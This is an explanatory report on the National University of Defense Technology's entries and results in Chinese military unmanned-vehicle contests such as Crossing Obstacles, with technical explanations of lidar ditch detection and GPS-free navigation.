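# NUDT teams in "Crossing Obstacles" and other Chinese military contests for unmanned vehicles

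## What the contest is and why NUDT enters it

Crossing Obstacles (跨越险阻) is a series of field contests in which the Chinese military tries out ground robots from universities, research institutes, state arms makers and private firms. It began in 2014, and the land force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has sponsored it since 2016. The robots have to cross rough country with nobody aboard while doing work that soldiers would otherwise do, such as scouting or hauling supplies. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university in Changsha, was among the first entrants and had already been building driverless cars for more than a decade.

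### Remote control and autonomy

An unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV, is a land vehicle with no one in it. Chakraborty and Basu (2010), in *Design of a Smart Unmanned Ground Vehicle for Hazardous Environments*, define it broadly as any mechanised equipment that moves over the ground and carries something, but not a human being. Their definition doesn't specify whether a person drives the vehicle remotely or it drives itself.

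A person drives a remote-controlled vehicle from a distance, usually by watching a camera picture and sending steering commands by radio. China Daily's *An open road lies ahead for unmanned, robot vehicles* (2014) gives as a typical case the American TALON, which US forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan, among other things against roadside bombs. An autonomous vehicle senses the ground, chooses a path and works its own steering, throttle and brakes. Many machines fall in between. Chakraborty and Basu call a vehicle "semi-autonomous" only if its path comes partly from an operator and partly from its own sensors. One machine may also have several modes. Army Recognition (2014) described a six-wheeled Chinese vehicle at that year's Zhuhai air show that had four: accompanying, remote control, semi-automatic and fully automatic. It is therefore hard to judge how autonomous a robot was when it crossed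 a field unmanned without knowing which mode it was in.

Road cars have a finer scale. *The key technology toward the self-driving car* (Zhao, Liang and Chen, 2018) uses the one from the US road-safety regulator. At level 0 the driver does everything. Level 1 automates single functions, such as braking, and level 2 combines them. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and returns control to the driver when they end. At level 4 it handles the entire trip. The scale fits a military UGV awkwardly because level 3 requires a driver who can take back control, and a UGV's driver is at the far end of a radio link.

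Armies want autonomy in large part because an enemy can jam the link between a vehicle and its operator. *China's Industrial and Military Robotics Development* (Ray, Atha and colleagues, 2016), a study for a US congressional commission, found Chinese military writers agreeing that an American drone will abandon its mission and fly home if it loses communications or navigation. A remotely steered ground vehicle would be stuck in the same situation.

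### Why open country is harder than a street

Marked streets simplify much of a driverless car's task. According to Zhao and colleagues, the car matches its position to a digital map, and the most detailed maps record the type and width of each lane, the slope and curvature of the road, guardrails and roadside landmarks. Its sensors then detect a few kinds of feature, chiefly kerbs, road signs and obstacles. The main sensor is usually lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and so builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Cameras provide information that lidar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light.

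Off the road, most of that list disappears. There are no lanes to keep to, and the vehicle has to judge whether it can drive on the ground ahead, which often can't be determined from shape alone. Tall grass may return laser pulses much as a bank of earth does, and mud can look as flat as gravel. The hardest obstacles to detect are ditches, pits and drops, which engineers call negative obstacles. A rock rises above the ground and reflects the laser, but a ditch shows up mostly as missing measurements, and a low sensor may not detect it until the vehicle is close. Cameras also had problems when the Chinese contests were about to begin. *Robots in Disguise* (Tang, 2011), a Beijing Review article, quotes an official of China's National Natural Science Foundation on how hard it was to tell a shadow from an actual obstacle, and how the right answer might come too late to use.

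Locating the vehicle also gets harder. Satellite positioning gives an absolute location, but mountains and buildings disturb the signal, as Zhao and colleagues note. The usual backup is inertial navigation, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up from the last known position. The computer integrates acceleration twice to get distance, so a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. One of the better commercial units that Zhao and colleagues list has an accelerometer error of up to a thousandth of gravity, or about 0.01 metres per second squared. If an error that large went uncorrected for one minute, the calculated position would be off by nearly 18 metres. Vibration on rough ground adds further errors.

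Road cars combine the two methods and use each to correct the other. Where neither is good enough, a vehicle can build a map from its sensor data and locate itself on that map as it moves, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping. This works without satellites or a prior map, but it depends on the same lidar and cameras that are less reliable in open country.

### The American precedent

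The best-known military attempt to overcome these problems with a race is the Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA had been funding driverless vehicles for two decades; *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) dates its Autonomous Land Vehicle programme, which involved Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, to 1983. In March 2004 it tried a race instead, offering $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across about 240 km of the Mojave Desert within a time limit. No vehicle finished. A converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon got farthest, but it got stuck on a rock after less than 12 km.

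DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005, on a 212 km desert course. This time five of the 23 finalists finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and Stanford's car won in 6 hours 54 minutes. The two courses were different, so the results are not exactly comparable, but 22 of the 23 finalists got farther than the best vehicle had in 2004. Evidently a race could lead university teams to make a lot of progress in nineteen months.

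Like the Grand Challenge, Crossing Obstacles is an open contest on real ground with a military sponsor. The Grand Challenge set one task, a timed drive over a long route, while the Chinese contest divides entrants into groups with separate military jobs, including reconnaissance and mountain transport. It therefore has several winners each time and no single figure, like "five finishers", that an outsider could use to track progress from one contest to the next.

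### Names, sponsors and years

English-language accounts translate the contest's Chinese name differently, which makes it easy to mistake one series for several. Ray and colleagues call it *Leap Over Treacherous Paths*. Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* (2016) uses *Conquer Obstacle*. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses *Overcoming Obstacles*. *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018), an unsigned blog post that draws on China's defence ministry, uses *Crossing Obstacles*.

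The sponsor has changed once. The General Armaments Department, which ran weapons development for the whole PLA until the military reform of 2016, held the 2014 contest. In October 2016 Ray and colleagues still thought it unclear who would host the next one. Army Recognition's report of that next contest names the sponsor as the PLA Army's Equipment Department, which buys and develops the Army's equipment. Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, wrote in *The PLA's AI Competitions* (The Diplomat, November 2020) that the department works through its own research academy, which sets the requirements and content. Clay counts the Army's series from 2016 but traces the idea to the 2014 event, and considers the series probably the PLA's oldest AI contest.

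Clay quotes an officer of the General Armaments Department who said the contest was meant to "verify autonomous vehicles' battlefield adaptability", that is, to see whether machines that worked for their builders would also work in the field. The officer said it was also meant to find new routes to military innovation and speed up autonomous technology. Later accounts give similar aims. Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs* says the 2016 contest was meant to explore robotic technologies that might suit PLA service. According to the blog post, the organisers in 2018 wanted to see vehicles cross very difficult terrain while performing tasks. These aims come from the event's sponsors, so they are evidence of what the Army was looking for but not of whether it found it.

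The second purpose explains the guest list. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which means drawing civilian universities and companies into military research and supply, and the contest is open to institutions inside and outside the PLA. The defence ministry's figures for 2018, as *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* reports them, give an idea of the mixture:

| Kind of entrant, 2018 | Number of lead organisations |
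|---|---|
| Private enterprises | 26 |
| Military and political colleges | 14 |
| Research institutes | 11 |
| State-owned enterprises | 10 |
| Total | 61 |

Private firms were the largest group among the 61 organisations, which entered 136 teams in total, but the figures do not break down the teams by type of organisation. In 2014, the year of the first contest, the state arms company China North Industries Group (Norinco) opened what China Daily called the country's first research centre for UGVs. Norinco teams entered the contest in 2016.

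The contests of 2014, 2016 and 2018 are well attested. Clay wrote in The Diplomat that the contest due in 2020 was postponed to 2021, but gave no reason. CSET lists an official notice in which the 2023 contest is called the fifth. If 2014 was the first, there was exactly one contest between 2018 and 2023, most likely the postponed one. This is an inference from the numbering, as general searches in Chinese found no account of the 2021 contest. They also found nothing for 2025 or 2026, but such coarse searches could easily miss a contest. CSET's second table, compiled mainly from Chinese press reports of 2023 to 2025, includes the series again but gives no year for it.

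### NUDT and its driverless cars

NUDT began in 1953 as a military engineering academy in Harbin, in China's far north-east, and had moved to Changsha by the time it took its present name in 1978. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In 2016, Ray and colleagues described it as under the dual leadership of the defence and education ministries. The National University of Defense Technology's *At A Glance* lists 14 colleges and institutes, and lists the Tianhe supercomputers and work on the BeiDou satellite positioning system among the university's main achievements. The College of Intelligence Science and Technology is the most relevant here because it works on robots and autonomous vehicles. In 2016, Ray and colleagues found robotics research, including guidance and control, in the automatic control department of what was then the College of Mechatronic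 Engineering and Automation.

NUDT's work on cars goes back to the 1990s and, if Professor He Hangen remembers correctly, to a rejection at a 1996 seminar. He Hangen told Tang that Japanese experts there turned Chinese researchers away from a proposed multinational project because China had no unmanned vehicle of its own. He Hangen and his colleague Dai Bin led a team that had one running in 2001, at up to 76 km/h. Tang calls it China's first, but Beijing Institute of Technology's *Scientific Research* says the first was the ATB-1, which the institute and other universities developed in the 1990s. By 2003 the NUDT team had reached 170 km/h, which Tang reports as a world record.

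The team became known for the HQ3, a converted Hongqi saloon that it exhibited in 2007 at the 14th World Conference on Intelligent Transport Systems. On 14 July 2011 the HQ3 drove 286 km by motorway from Changsha to Wuhan in 3 hours 20 minutes, according to the China Daily report *Car takes long drive* (Hao, 2011). It overtook 67 other cars and drove through fog, thundershowers and stretches with unclear lane markings.

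Hao reports that the car made the trip without a human driver, and quotes Dai as saying that the team set a maximum speed and left everything else to the car. But Dai also told Tang that humans intervened for less than 1 percent of the total, against a usual limit of 3 percent for calling a drive autonomous. If that means distance, people may have driven up to about three kilometres. The claim that includes some intervention is more believable, since a team has little reason to invent interventions, and it is still a very good result for 2011. Both figures come from the team.

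The HQ3 made the trip without satellite positioning, using its cameras, radar and lasers instead. Tang presents this as a deliberate difference from foreign cars that relied on GPS and digital maps. Driving without satellite positioning would be useful in a forest or a valley, but a motorway is one of the most orderly places to drive, since traffic moves in the same direction and the lanes normally have no ditches.

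NUDT also had experience in civilian contests. In 2009 it was among seven groups at the first Intelligent Vehicles Future Challenge, held under the National Natural Science Foundation. In 2011 the event moved onto real roads in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, with tests such as reading traffic signs and making a U-turn, and Zhao and colleagues list an NUDT car as that year's best. Over the next three years, the PLA's Military Transportation University won twice and Beijing Institute of Technology, with the carmaker BYD, won once. NUDT later competed against both schools again in Crossing Obstacles.

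NUDT's reasons for entering are easy to guess, even without a statement from the university. It is a military school, and the contest's sponsors decide what equipment the military develops. Its cars had done well on roads, but a military vehicle may have to leave them. The 2014 contest offered a test on open ground against much the same rivals, and NUDT teams came first and second.

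## The contests of 2014 and 2016 and NUDT's vehicles

### First and second place in 2014

In July 2014, about three months before the first contest's vehicles may have appeared in the press, a senior engineer told China Daily that Chinese UGVs had come a long way since the mid-1990s but still lagged behind those of the United States, Germany and Israel. The engineer, Meng Hong, was deputy director of a Norinco vehicle institute. General searches found no account of where the first contest took place, how many teams entered or what the organisers asked of them, and no list of results.

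We know NUDT's placing from a technical paper, *LiDAR Based Negative Obstacle Detection for Field Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Shang, Hu and colleagues, 2015). It describes a way to find ditches with lidar and reports that two vehicles using this method came first and second in "Overcome Danger 2014", the paper's translation of the contest's name. He Hangen, who had led NUDT's early work on driverless cars, is a co-author. He Hangen and Shang also co-wrote an earlier version of the work, *A novel setup method of 3D LIDAR for negative obstacle detection* (Shang, An and colleagues, 2014), which gives NUDT's College of Mechatronic Engineering and Automation as the address of all its authors.

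The winners reported the result themselves. It is probably true, since the losing teams read the same journals and would have noticed a false claim. But it would mean more if we knew how many vehicles the winners beat, and by how much.

Photographs from that autumn may show some of the contest's vehicles. Popular Science's *Chinese Autonomous Tanks*, from October 2014, describes pictures of a tracked troop carrier of 1960s design with three sensor stations on its front, a four-wheeled scout vehicle with two white sensor domes, a Chinese-built Humvee with its cabin cut off, and a chassis made for airborne troops. The article mentions neither a contest nor NUDT, but the date fits and similar chassis appeared at the 2016 contest. The magazine argued that the vehicles probably drove themselves, because they seemed to carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and a remote-controlled vehicle usually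 needs only cameras. That is a fair guess about what their builders intended, but the photographs don't show how well the vehicles drove.

### How far ahead a lidar can see a ditch

The contest paper is about ditches because they limit how fast a vehicle can safely cross open country. To a sensor, a rock looks half as big when it is twice as far away, but a ditch looks only about a quarter as big because the sensor also sees it at a shallower angle. *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation* (Goodin, Carrillo and colleagues, 2021) gives an approximate formula from earlier work. If the sensor is at height *h* and the ditch is *w* wide, with its near edge *x* away, the visible part of the ditch fills an angle of about *hw*/(*x*(*x* + *w*)) radians.

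The round numbers in this example don't describe any particular NUDT vehicle. A lidar 2 m above the ground is approaching a ditch 1 m wide. The ditch spans about 1.0 degree of the lidar's vertical view at 10 m, but only 0.27 degrees at 20 m. If the beams are 0.4 degrees apart, which is typical of the large 64-beam units of the time, the whole ditch can fit between two beams at 20 m. A beam is certain to land in the ditch only when the lidar is within about 16 m.

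Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers about 4 m before the brakes act and almost 9 m while braking, so it needs 13 m to stop. That leaves 3 m to spare if a single beam is enough to trigger braking. One beam may well not be enough, since a puddle or the vehicle pitching over a bump can also cause a single odd reading. Software that waits for two beams can only be sure of getting them from about 11.5 m, which is too close for the vehicle to stop in time. At 40 km/h the vehicle needs 21 m, and even one beam may come too late.

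The sensor also detects very little of the ditch's depth, so a shallow rut and a deep trench can look much the same from a distance. The beam that just clears the near edge strikes the far wall only *hw*/*x* below ground level, which in this example is 20 cm at 10 m and 10 cm at 20 m.

Goodin and colleagues tested how bad the problem was by simulating an off-road buggy, with a lidar 2 m up, driving toward a hole 1 m across and 0.6 m deep. Their formulas predicted that the buggy would detect the hole from less than 10 m away, but in the more realistic simulation it never did, at any speed. This was partly because the detection method had to measure the shape of the hole's inside, and so needed to see well down into it. A lidar on a drone 40 m up found the hole from 60 to 110 m away, but that requires a second machine. A vehicle on its own has to rely on faint signs of a ditch, which NUDT's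 method was designed to detect.

### NUDT's method

The team began by moving the lidar. Most driverless cars of the period carried one large lidar upright on the roof, where the vehicle's own body blocks its view of the ground nearby. *A feature matching and fusion-based positive obstacle detection algorithm* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper that shares two authors with the ditch paper, calculates the size of this blind area by treating the vehicle as a box. The width of the blind strip on each side is half the vehicle's width, multiplied by the vehicle's height and divided by the lidar's height above the roof. A vehicle 1.8 m wide and 1.8 m tall with a lidar half a metre above its roof would have a blind strip of more than 3 m on either side. The strip matters little on a road with kerbs, but on a narrow track it could easily contain a ditch.

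Wu and colleagues instead put two compact lidars on the roof, one on each side, leaning outwards and forwards. The angles must be set so that the lasers never shine directly into each other, which would damage the sensors. The angles also determine how close to the vehicle the lidars can detect objects and how much their fields of view overlap in front.

Leaning the sensors also puts more laser points on the ground. A spinning lidar takes readings much closer together along the circle each beam sweeps than between one beam and the next. When the lidar is upright, those circles run across the vehicle's path, so a ditch across the path can fall in the wide gap between them and be missed. Leaning the lidar makes parts of the circles run along the path, so a single beam can take closely spaced readings as it passes over the near edge, across the ditch and onto the far wall.

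Shang and colleagues then derived a mathematical model to predict what that series should look like. It calculates where the points of one sweep, or scan line, will fall on the ground, given how the lidar is mounted. They could add an imaginary ditch to the model and calculate how the points would move. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR-Based Negative Obstacle Detection for Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Orchards*, describe the typical pattern. On flat ground the points get steadily further apart with distance. At a ditch the spacing suddenly increases, and the next points lie below the surrounding ground. These points are also bunched together, because the laser hits a steep wall almost head-on instead of skimming along the ground.

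The software then looks for places where the real scan matches the simulated one. The simulated pattern has to change with distance, because the same ditch produces a wide jump and many wall points up close but only a few points from far away. The 2014 version of the method used two of these signs, the width of the gap and the back wall, and a trained classifier to separate ditches from ordinary ground.

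Last, the method combines evidence from both lidars and from successive moments as the vehicle moves, using Bayes' rule to weight each sign of a ditch. In an invented example, if the odds of a ditch at some spot are 1 to 9 and the lidar detects a sign five times as common at ditches as on flat ground, the odds rise to 5 to 9, or a 36 percent chance. A second such sign raises the chance to 74 percent and a third to 93 percent. The software can therefore ignore a single odd reading and still react to several weak ones. But multiplying the odds this way assumes that the readings are independent, and a clump of grass that looks like a ditch in one scan will probably look like one in the next.

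Shang and colleagues report that their method detected ditches from 20 percent further away than the best existing techniques and cut computing time by two orders of magnitude. In the example above, 20 percent more range would raise the highest safe speed from about 35 km/h to just under 39. Halving the half-second delay would add about 3 km/h, so the faster computing might have raised the safe speed nearly as much as the longer range did, depending on how much of a vehicle's delay came from this calculation. These gains are useful but small. We can't tell from them whether ditches decided the contest, and a good driving system also has to do much more than detect ditches.

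Later work by other groups suggests that the main ideas were sound. Xie and colleagues say that NUDT's mounting partly inspired their own. They tilted a different type of lidar 40 degrees on a small orchard robot, which shrank the blind area in front from about 3 m to 0.21 m. Their system detected 92.7 percent of the ditches and holes it met, but only from within about 8 m, which is enough for an orchard but far too short for the vehicle in the example. *Negative Obstacle Detection in Unstructured Environment Based on Multiple LiDARs*, a Chinese paper of 2017, also uses jumps in distance and dense points on the back wall, and combines data from several sensors and moments by Bayes' rule, so other teams could build something similar soon after 2014.

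### The 2016 contest

The 2016 contest is much better documented, although nearly all the basic facts come from the PLA. According to the official report, as carried by Army Recognition, 73 teams from 44 universities, institutes and companies entered a preliminary round from 6 to 13 September at Tahe in Heilongjiang, in the far north of China. Of these, 22 went through to the final. Shephard Media gives the same dates and numbers but credits PLA Daily, so it isn't independent confirmation.

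The final ended in Beijing on 18 October. It took place on realistic ground and had three kinds of task: carrying out missions in open country, searching and scouting an urban battlefield, and moving loads through mountains. The organisers divided the teams into five groups according to their machines' platform, weight, function and structure. Popular Science's *China's army hosts an autonomous robot contest* describes the groups and some of the finalists:

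| Class | Machines | Finalists described |
|---|---|---|
| A | Highly autonomous cars | Converted civilian SUVs; SMART 1, a tracked vehicle from the Military Transportation University |
| B | All-terrain autonomous vehicles | NUDT's Desert Wolf; a 4x4 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| C | Small tracked robots for urban scouting and bomb disposal | Five, including Beijing Motors and Qingdao Hi Tech Corporation |
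| D | Legged robots | Four-legged robots from Shandong University and Norinco; Beijing Jiaotong University's Iron Horse |
| E | Cargo carriers | Two six-wheeled trucks; a pair of linked four-wheeled robots from Sunward, an equipment maker |

Class C had five finalists and class D had three, so the other 14 of the 22 places must have gone to the larger vehicles in the other classes. The article calls the machines in classes A and B autonomous, but is less clear about the small robots. Bomb-disposal robots elsewhere were mostly remote-controlled at the time, and the tasks given for class C could be done by remote control. Winning one class may therefore have required much more autonomy than winning another.

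### What one entrant had to build

Notes by Zhou, a competitor, in *Unmanned Ground Systems Challenge* give a better idea of the technical demands than the official report does. Zhou describes working with three teammates from the State Key Laboratory of Robotics on a vehicle for the October 2016 event. Zhou's part was to map the surroundings and track the vehicle's position after it lost its GPS signal.

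The vehicle carried lidars with 1, 32 and 64 beams. The team first calibrated them so that their measurements of the same point would match, then merged their readings into one cloud of points. To find the road, the software used a method called RANSAC, which picks a few points at random, fits a flat plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to that plane. After many tries, it keeps the plane with the most points near it. A bush or a rock doesn't spoil the result, because its points don't fit the plane. The method is less suited to open country, where the ground may be too uneven for any single plane to describe.

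From this the team made a grid map, which divides the ground into small squares and stores what the sensors have found in each. The software turned the map into an image and extracted the centre line of the road, so that the vehicle had a line to follow where there were no painted lanes. Zhou also mentions filling in certain points by hand when merging the laser data, but it isn't clear whether the team did this during the contest or while preparing for it.

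Zhou tried two methods of positioning without GPS. The first tracks recognisable points from one camera picture to the next and works out the camera's movement. A single camera can't distinguish a short movement past nearby objects from a long movement past distant ones, so Zhou combined it with inertial sensors, which measure the motion directly. The second method lines up each laser scan with earlier ones and infers the movement from the shift between them. The camera method tends to fail in poor light, and the laser method in bare fields, where the scans all look alike and are hard to line up. Both also drift, as inertial navigation does, until the vehicle recognises a place it has already mapped or picks up a satellite again.

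Zhou presents these methods as a way to meet the event's requirements, which suggests that the organisers expected at least some vehicles to drive without satellite positioning. NUDT's HQ3 had already done so on its 2011 drive to Wuhan, but it had a motorway to follow, whereas Zhou's team first had to find the road.

### Desert Wolf and the missing results

Desert Wolf, NUDT's known finalist, was built for rougher ground than the HQ3. It used the four-wheel-drive chassis of the QL-550, an armoured reconnaissance vehicle, according to a picture caption in *An Autonomous Robot Contest*, a fuller copy of the Popular Science article. Starting from a military vehicle lets the university concentrate on the sensors and software, since the chassis can already cross the country that scouts have to cross. The Chinese Academy of Sciences made the same choice for its class B finalist. These accounts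 don't specify Desert Wolf's sensors, speed or score, or whether it used the ditch detector from 2014.

They also do not give its final placing. The official report lists NUDT first among the entrants but names only two of the five champions, the Military Transportation University and Sunward. Judging by the list of finalists, the Military Transportation University probably won class A with SMART 1, and Sunward probably won class E with its linked carriers. If so, the report does not name the winner of class B, and Desert Wolf could have finished anywhere from first to last among the finalists. No full list of results has turned up. NUDT took first and second place in 2014, but its 2016 result is unknown, and its absence from the report's named champions does not show that it lost.

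## Contests from 2018 to 2026, on land and elsewhere

### From one vehicle to several

The next ground contest ran from 12 to 23 September 2018 at a training ground in Changping, a district of Beijing. It had 136 teams from 61 organisations, while Army Recognition reported 73 teams from 44 organisations for the 2016 contest. The number of teams grew faster than the number of organisations, so much of the growth came from organisations that entered several teams. The comparison is rough, because the defence ministry counted only "leading units" in 2018 and may have left out junior partners in joint teams.

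*China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* lists four categories and ten groups, twice as many groups as in 2016, but names no winners. Its one photograph shows a vehicle with six triangular track units in place of wheels. Short tracks like these spread the weight over soft ground and grip well on steps and rubble, but they are heavier than wheels and waste energy on hard surfaces.

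Clay describes the 2018 tasks in The Diplomat. Autonomous movement, reconnaissance, legged robots and mountain transport all had some counterpart in 2016, although the mountain vehicles now also had to scout, strike and break through defences. The accounts of 2016 contain nothing like the remaining task, "air and ground coordinated blockade and control". Presumably drones watch an area while ground vehicles close it off, which a single ground vehicle can't do.

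A drone could also spot ditches for the vehicle, as in the simulations by Goodin and colleagues. But the drone has to send the ditch's position to the vehicle, and each machine has its own estimate of where it is. If they lose satellite positioning and their estimates drift 2 m apart, the vehicle may steer around a patch of grass and drive into the ditch. The machines therefore need a common map, or one of them has to keep the other in view.

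The Army planned a more ambitious contest for 2020. Clay lists one event for a "recon-strike" swarm of air and ground machines and another for animal-like robots that fight alongside soldiers. In a recon-strike swarm, some machines find targets and others attack them, so the software also has to assign targets without sending two machines after the same one. The contest was postponed to 2021, and it isn't clear whether either event took place.

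By 2023 the format had changed again. CSET lists separate competitions for complete scenarios, new concepts and algorithms in that year's notice. A scenario competition suits teams with working machines, since scouting, movement and communications all have to work together. The other two may not have required a vehicle, which would have made them cheaper to enter. This also makes the 2023 prizes harder to interpret, because a first prize might be for a robot that crossed a valley or for a design on paper.

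According to CSET, the notice for a separate military contest in 2025 described a ground part in which several vehicles would move loads through a town, with changing destinations and routes. A computer can find the best way to divide the loads among the vehicles, but it needs to know how long each trip will take. If a street turns out to be blocked, the vehicles have to divide the loads again while moving, and one that has lost contact may keep following the old plan.

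Another part of the 2025 contest required a drone to follow a moving ground vehicle and land on it. If the vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second and its radioed position is 0.2 seconds old when the drone uses it, the vehicle will be 1 m further on than the drone expects. If the message also includes the vehicle's speed, the drone can correct for this, and the error is only 8 cm even if the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared. But if jamming blocks the messages for a second, the same braking causes an error of 2 m, enough to miss a small landing platform. A camera on the drone would reduce its dependence on radio, though dust and darkness would make the vehicle harder to see.

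The notices and task lists from 2018 to 2025 show a fairly clear change in what the organisers wanted. They show much less about what the machines could do, because none of them gives scores, finishing rates or how often a person had to take over.

### Two contests of 2026

Two contests in 2026 give a more mixed picture of how far the military and its partners had moved from remote control to autonomy. One was the final of a national student contest for unmanned systems, held in Shanghai on 12 and 13 September. *“智”汇青春 “志”铸国防*, a PLA Daily report by 吕, 王 and 张 (2026), puts the number of teams at 339, from 157 institutions. The contest's three main events were joint transport by drones and ground vehicles, a run by unmanned boats through difficult water, and combat between mixed teams of drones and ground vehicles. Organisers said all three emphasised autonomy.

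In the transport event, drones went ahead to identify supplies and drop them onto a ground vehicle, which then followed a line, crossed a bridge and got over obstacles by itself. The combat event was less automatic, at least in the match that 吕 and colleagues describe. A drone found the target, but a student steered the ground vehicle with a joystick to attack it. A joint air-ground event is therefore not necessarily evidence of autonomous driving.

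The rules had become stricter since the first student contest, when many teams bought commercial machines and made simple changes to them. In 2026 far more teams used their own equipment and algorithms, and one expert said that a team without its own core technology would struggle even to finish. The report doesn't mention NUDT.

The other contest was for soldiers who use small drones. In June 2026, 69 teams from across the armed forces met in Shijiazhuang, south-west of Beijing, for what the organisers called the first such contest open to the whole PLA. The skills tested included assembly, battlefield repair, piloting and cooperative use, according to the Xinhua report *“蜂影2026”全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛开赛* (李 and 解, 2026). One event timed competitors as they got a drone ready and used it, and another tested how precisely they could fly one low past obstacles.

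The contest included work on networking several drones, but much of it rewarded skill in flying and repairing them rather than software that could replace pilots and mechanics. *“蜂影2026”全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛闭幕* (李 and 解, 2026) reports that 36 teams and individuals received awards for single events and 13 units received team awards. It names none of them, so we don't know whether NUDT took part.

### NUDT's missing placings on land

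The public record does not appear to mention NUDT in the ground contests of 2018, 2021 and 2023. The accounts of 2018 and 2023 don't name it as an entrant, and nine searches found no NUDT placing for 2018 or any later year. However, none of the searches targeted the 2021 or 2023 contest by name or covered researchers' biographies, where academics often list their prizes, so a more thorough search might well find something.

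NUDT could be among the 14 "military and political colleges" that led teams in 2018, but the ministry's figures, as the blog post gives them, do not include the colleges' names. "Military and political" may be a mistranslation of a Chinese phrase for "military and civilian", because the ministry's list otherwise has no obvious place for civilian universities, several of which had reached the final in 2016.

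NUDT probably entered at least one of the three contests, given its research on driverless vehicles and its early success. The missing results are poor evidence either way, because its 2014 result is known only from a mention in a technical paper by its own researchers.

### NUDT in air, naval and algorithm contests

NUDT also entered the Air Force's "Intelligent Aerospace" drone contest, run by the Air Force Engineering University. Clay reports about 100 teams in 2018 and 112 in 2019, and names NUDT among the participants without giving a year or NUDT's placing. The drones had to recognise several targets, strike targets, plan routes as they flew and avoid collisions by themselves. The contest also included simulated air combat with two drones on each side.

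Some of this overlaps with work on ground vehicles, since they and drones both need to recognise objects and change their routes. But ditches are not obstacles for a drone in open air, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop and wait when its software fails to select an action, as a ground vehicle usually can. We don't know the result, and even a good result in one contest would be weak evidence about performance in the other.

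In the second half of 2023 NUDT entered the Navy's second "Golden Dolphin" contest, along with Peking University, the state shipbuilder CSSC and others. According to CSET, more than 100 teams took part. The contest had sections for electronic signals, underwater sound and the movements of targets at sea. In the section on target movements, algorithms had to detect and follow traces of targets and then classify ships and aircraft by their tracks. This tested software on sensor data and did not require teams to build a boat. CSET gives no placing for NUDT here either. It names a company called EXCERA and a research institute from Xi'an's electronics university as winners of the third Golden Dolphin contest, but does not give a full list.

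In the 2020 joint-operations contest, NUDT instead supported the host, the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, as did two state companies, CETC in electronics and CASIC in missiles. Clay does not say what each contributed. Competitors used the host's simulator to train algorithms that planned an attack on an island, with nearly a hundred units of 15 kinds, such as fighters, destroyers and air-defence missiles. The attacking side had to find targets, jam the defenders' electronics and strike two command posts. The Diplomat article interprets the scenario as an invasion of Taiwan.

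Supporting such a contest suggests that the military valued NUDT's expertise, but it isn't a competitive result. CSET also lists NUDT among the organisations that hosted contests, but doesn't specify which one it hosted. If a count of NUDT's appearances doesn't separate competing from supporting or hosting, a contest that it helped to run could be counted as a success.

NUDT's latest known win was in a design contest, the Weishi Cup for special equipment. A team led by Cui Ziyuan won the final, held in Nanjing on 28 and 29 November 2026. *“唯实杯”第四届特种装备创新设计大赛（国赛）落幕* (陈, 2026) reports more than 290 entries, including working devices and concepts. Experts inspected the entries and heard presentations in four groups, based on level of study and whether the team had built a device. The best five from each group then presented again in the final.

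陈 doesn't say what Cui's team designed or which group it came from, so the winning entry may not have been an unmanned vehicle, or even a physical object. First place is still a distinction in a field of that size. The lesser prizes are less impressive because the organisers gave out 186 of them, from first prizes down to merit awards.

### NUDT's titles in Egypt

NUDT publishes its results from the Unmanned Systems Innovation Competition in Cairo, so they are much easier to find. Egypt's defence ministry sponsors the contest, and the country's Military Technical College runs it. It began in 2016 and has separate events for ground vehicles, boats and other machines. The figures below come from NUDT's undated report on the seventh contest, probably held in 2023, and from NUDT (2024) on the eighth.

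| | Seventh contest | Eighth contest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors across all events | More than 30 teams | More than 40 |
| Ground event | 16 tasks in four parts | 16 tasks in three parts |
| NUDT in the ground event | First | First |
| NUDT in the maritime event | First | Third prize |
| NUDT in the satellite event | No entry mentioned | First |

The four parts of the ground event at the seventh contest were a technical oral defence, crossing difficult terrain, servicing equipment and navigating autonomously. In the oral defence, which counts toward the score, a team explains its design to judges and answers their questions. At the eighth contest NUDT's ground team, Kylin Honor, was the only one to get full marks for its oral defence.

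The Military Technical College's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Competition (UGVC)*, a set of instructions apparently written for the 2022 contest, places the event on the college's football ground and sandy terrain with artificial slopes and obstacles. The organisers chose an ordinary computer keyboard and a USB stick for the servicing task so that most robots' grippers could handle them. Other questions on the page concern a wagon, a number on a black box and a metal object that the robot has to detect.

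Plugging in a USB stick is hard for a robot because the gripper has to line up with a slot a few millimetres high, and a small error in the arm's position can push the stick against the casing. Driving a vehicle across a valley is a very different problem. Autonomous navigation was a separate part of the contest, which suggests that an operator could steer the robot in at least some of the other parts. In the 2024 maritime event, NUDT's team received an award for best operator, so human skill counted there.

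NUDT reports that from 2016 to the seventh contest it entered the ground event five times and won each time. It won again at the eighth. Luck can't explain this record, since one particular team among ten equally good ones would have a one-in-a-million chance of winning all six times. NUDT must have been much better prepared than its usual rivals, even as the names, and perhaps the members, of its teams changed. Its maritime results were less steady, with a win at the seventh contest and third place at the eighth, where it mentions changed rules among the difficulties.

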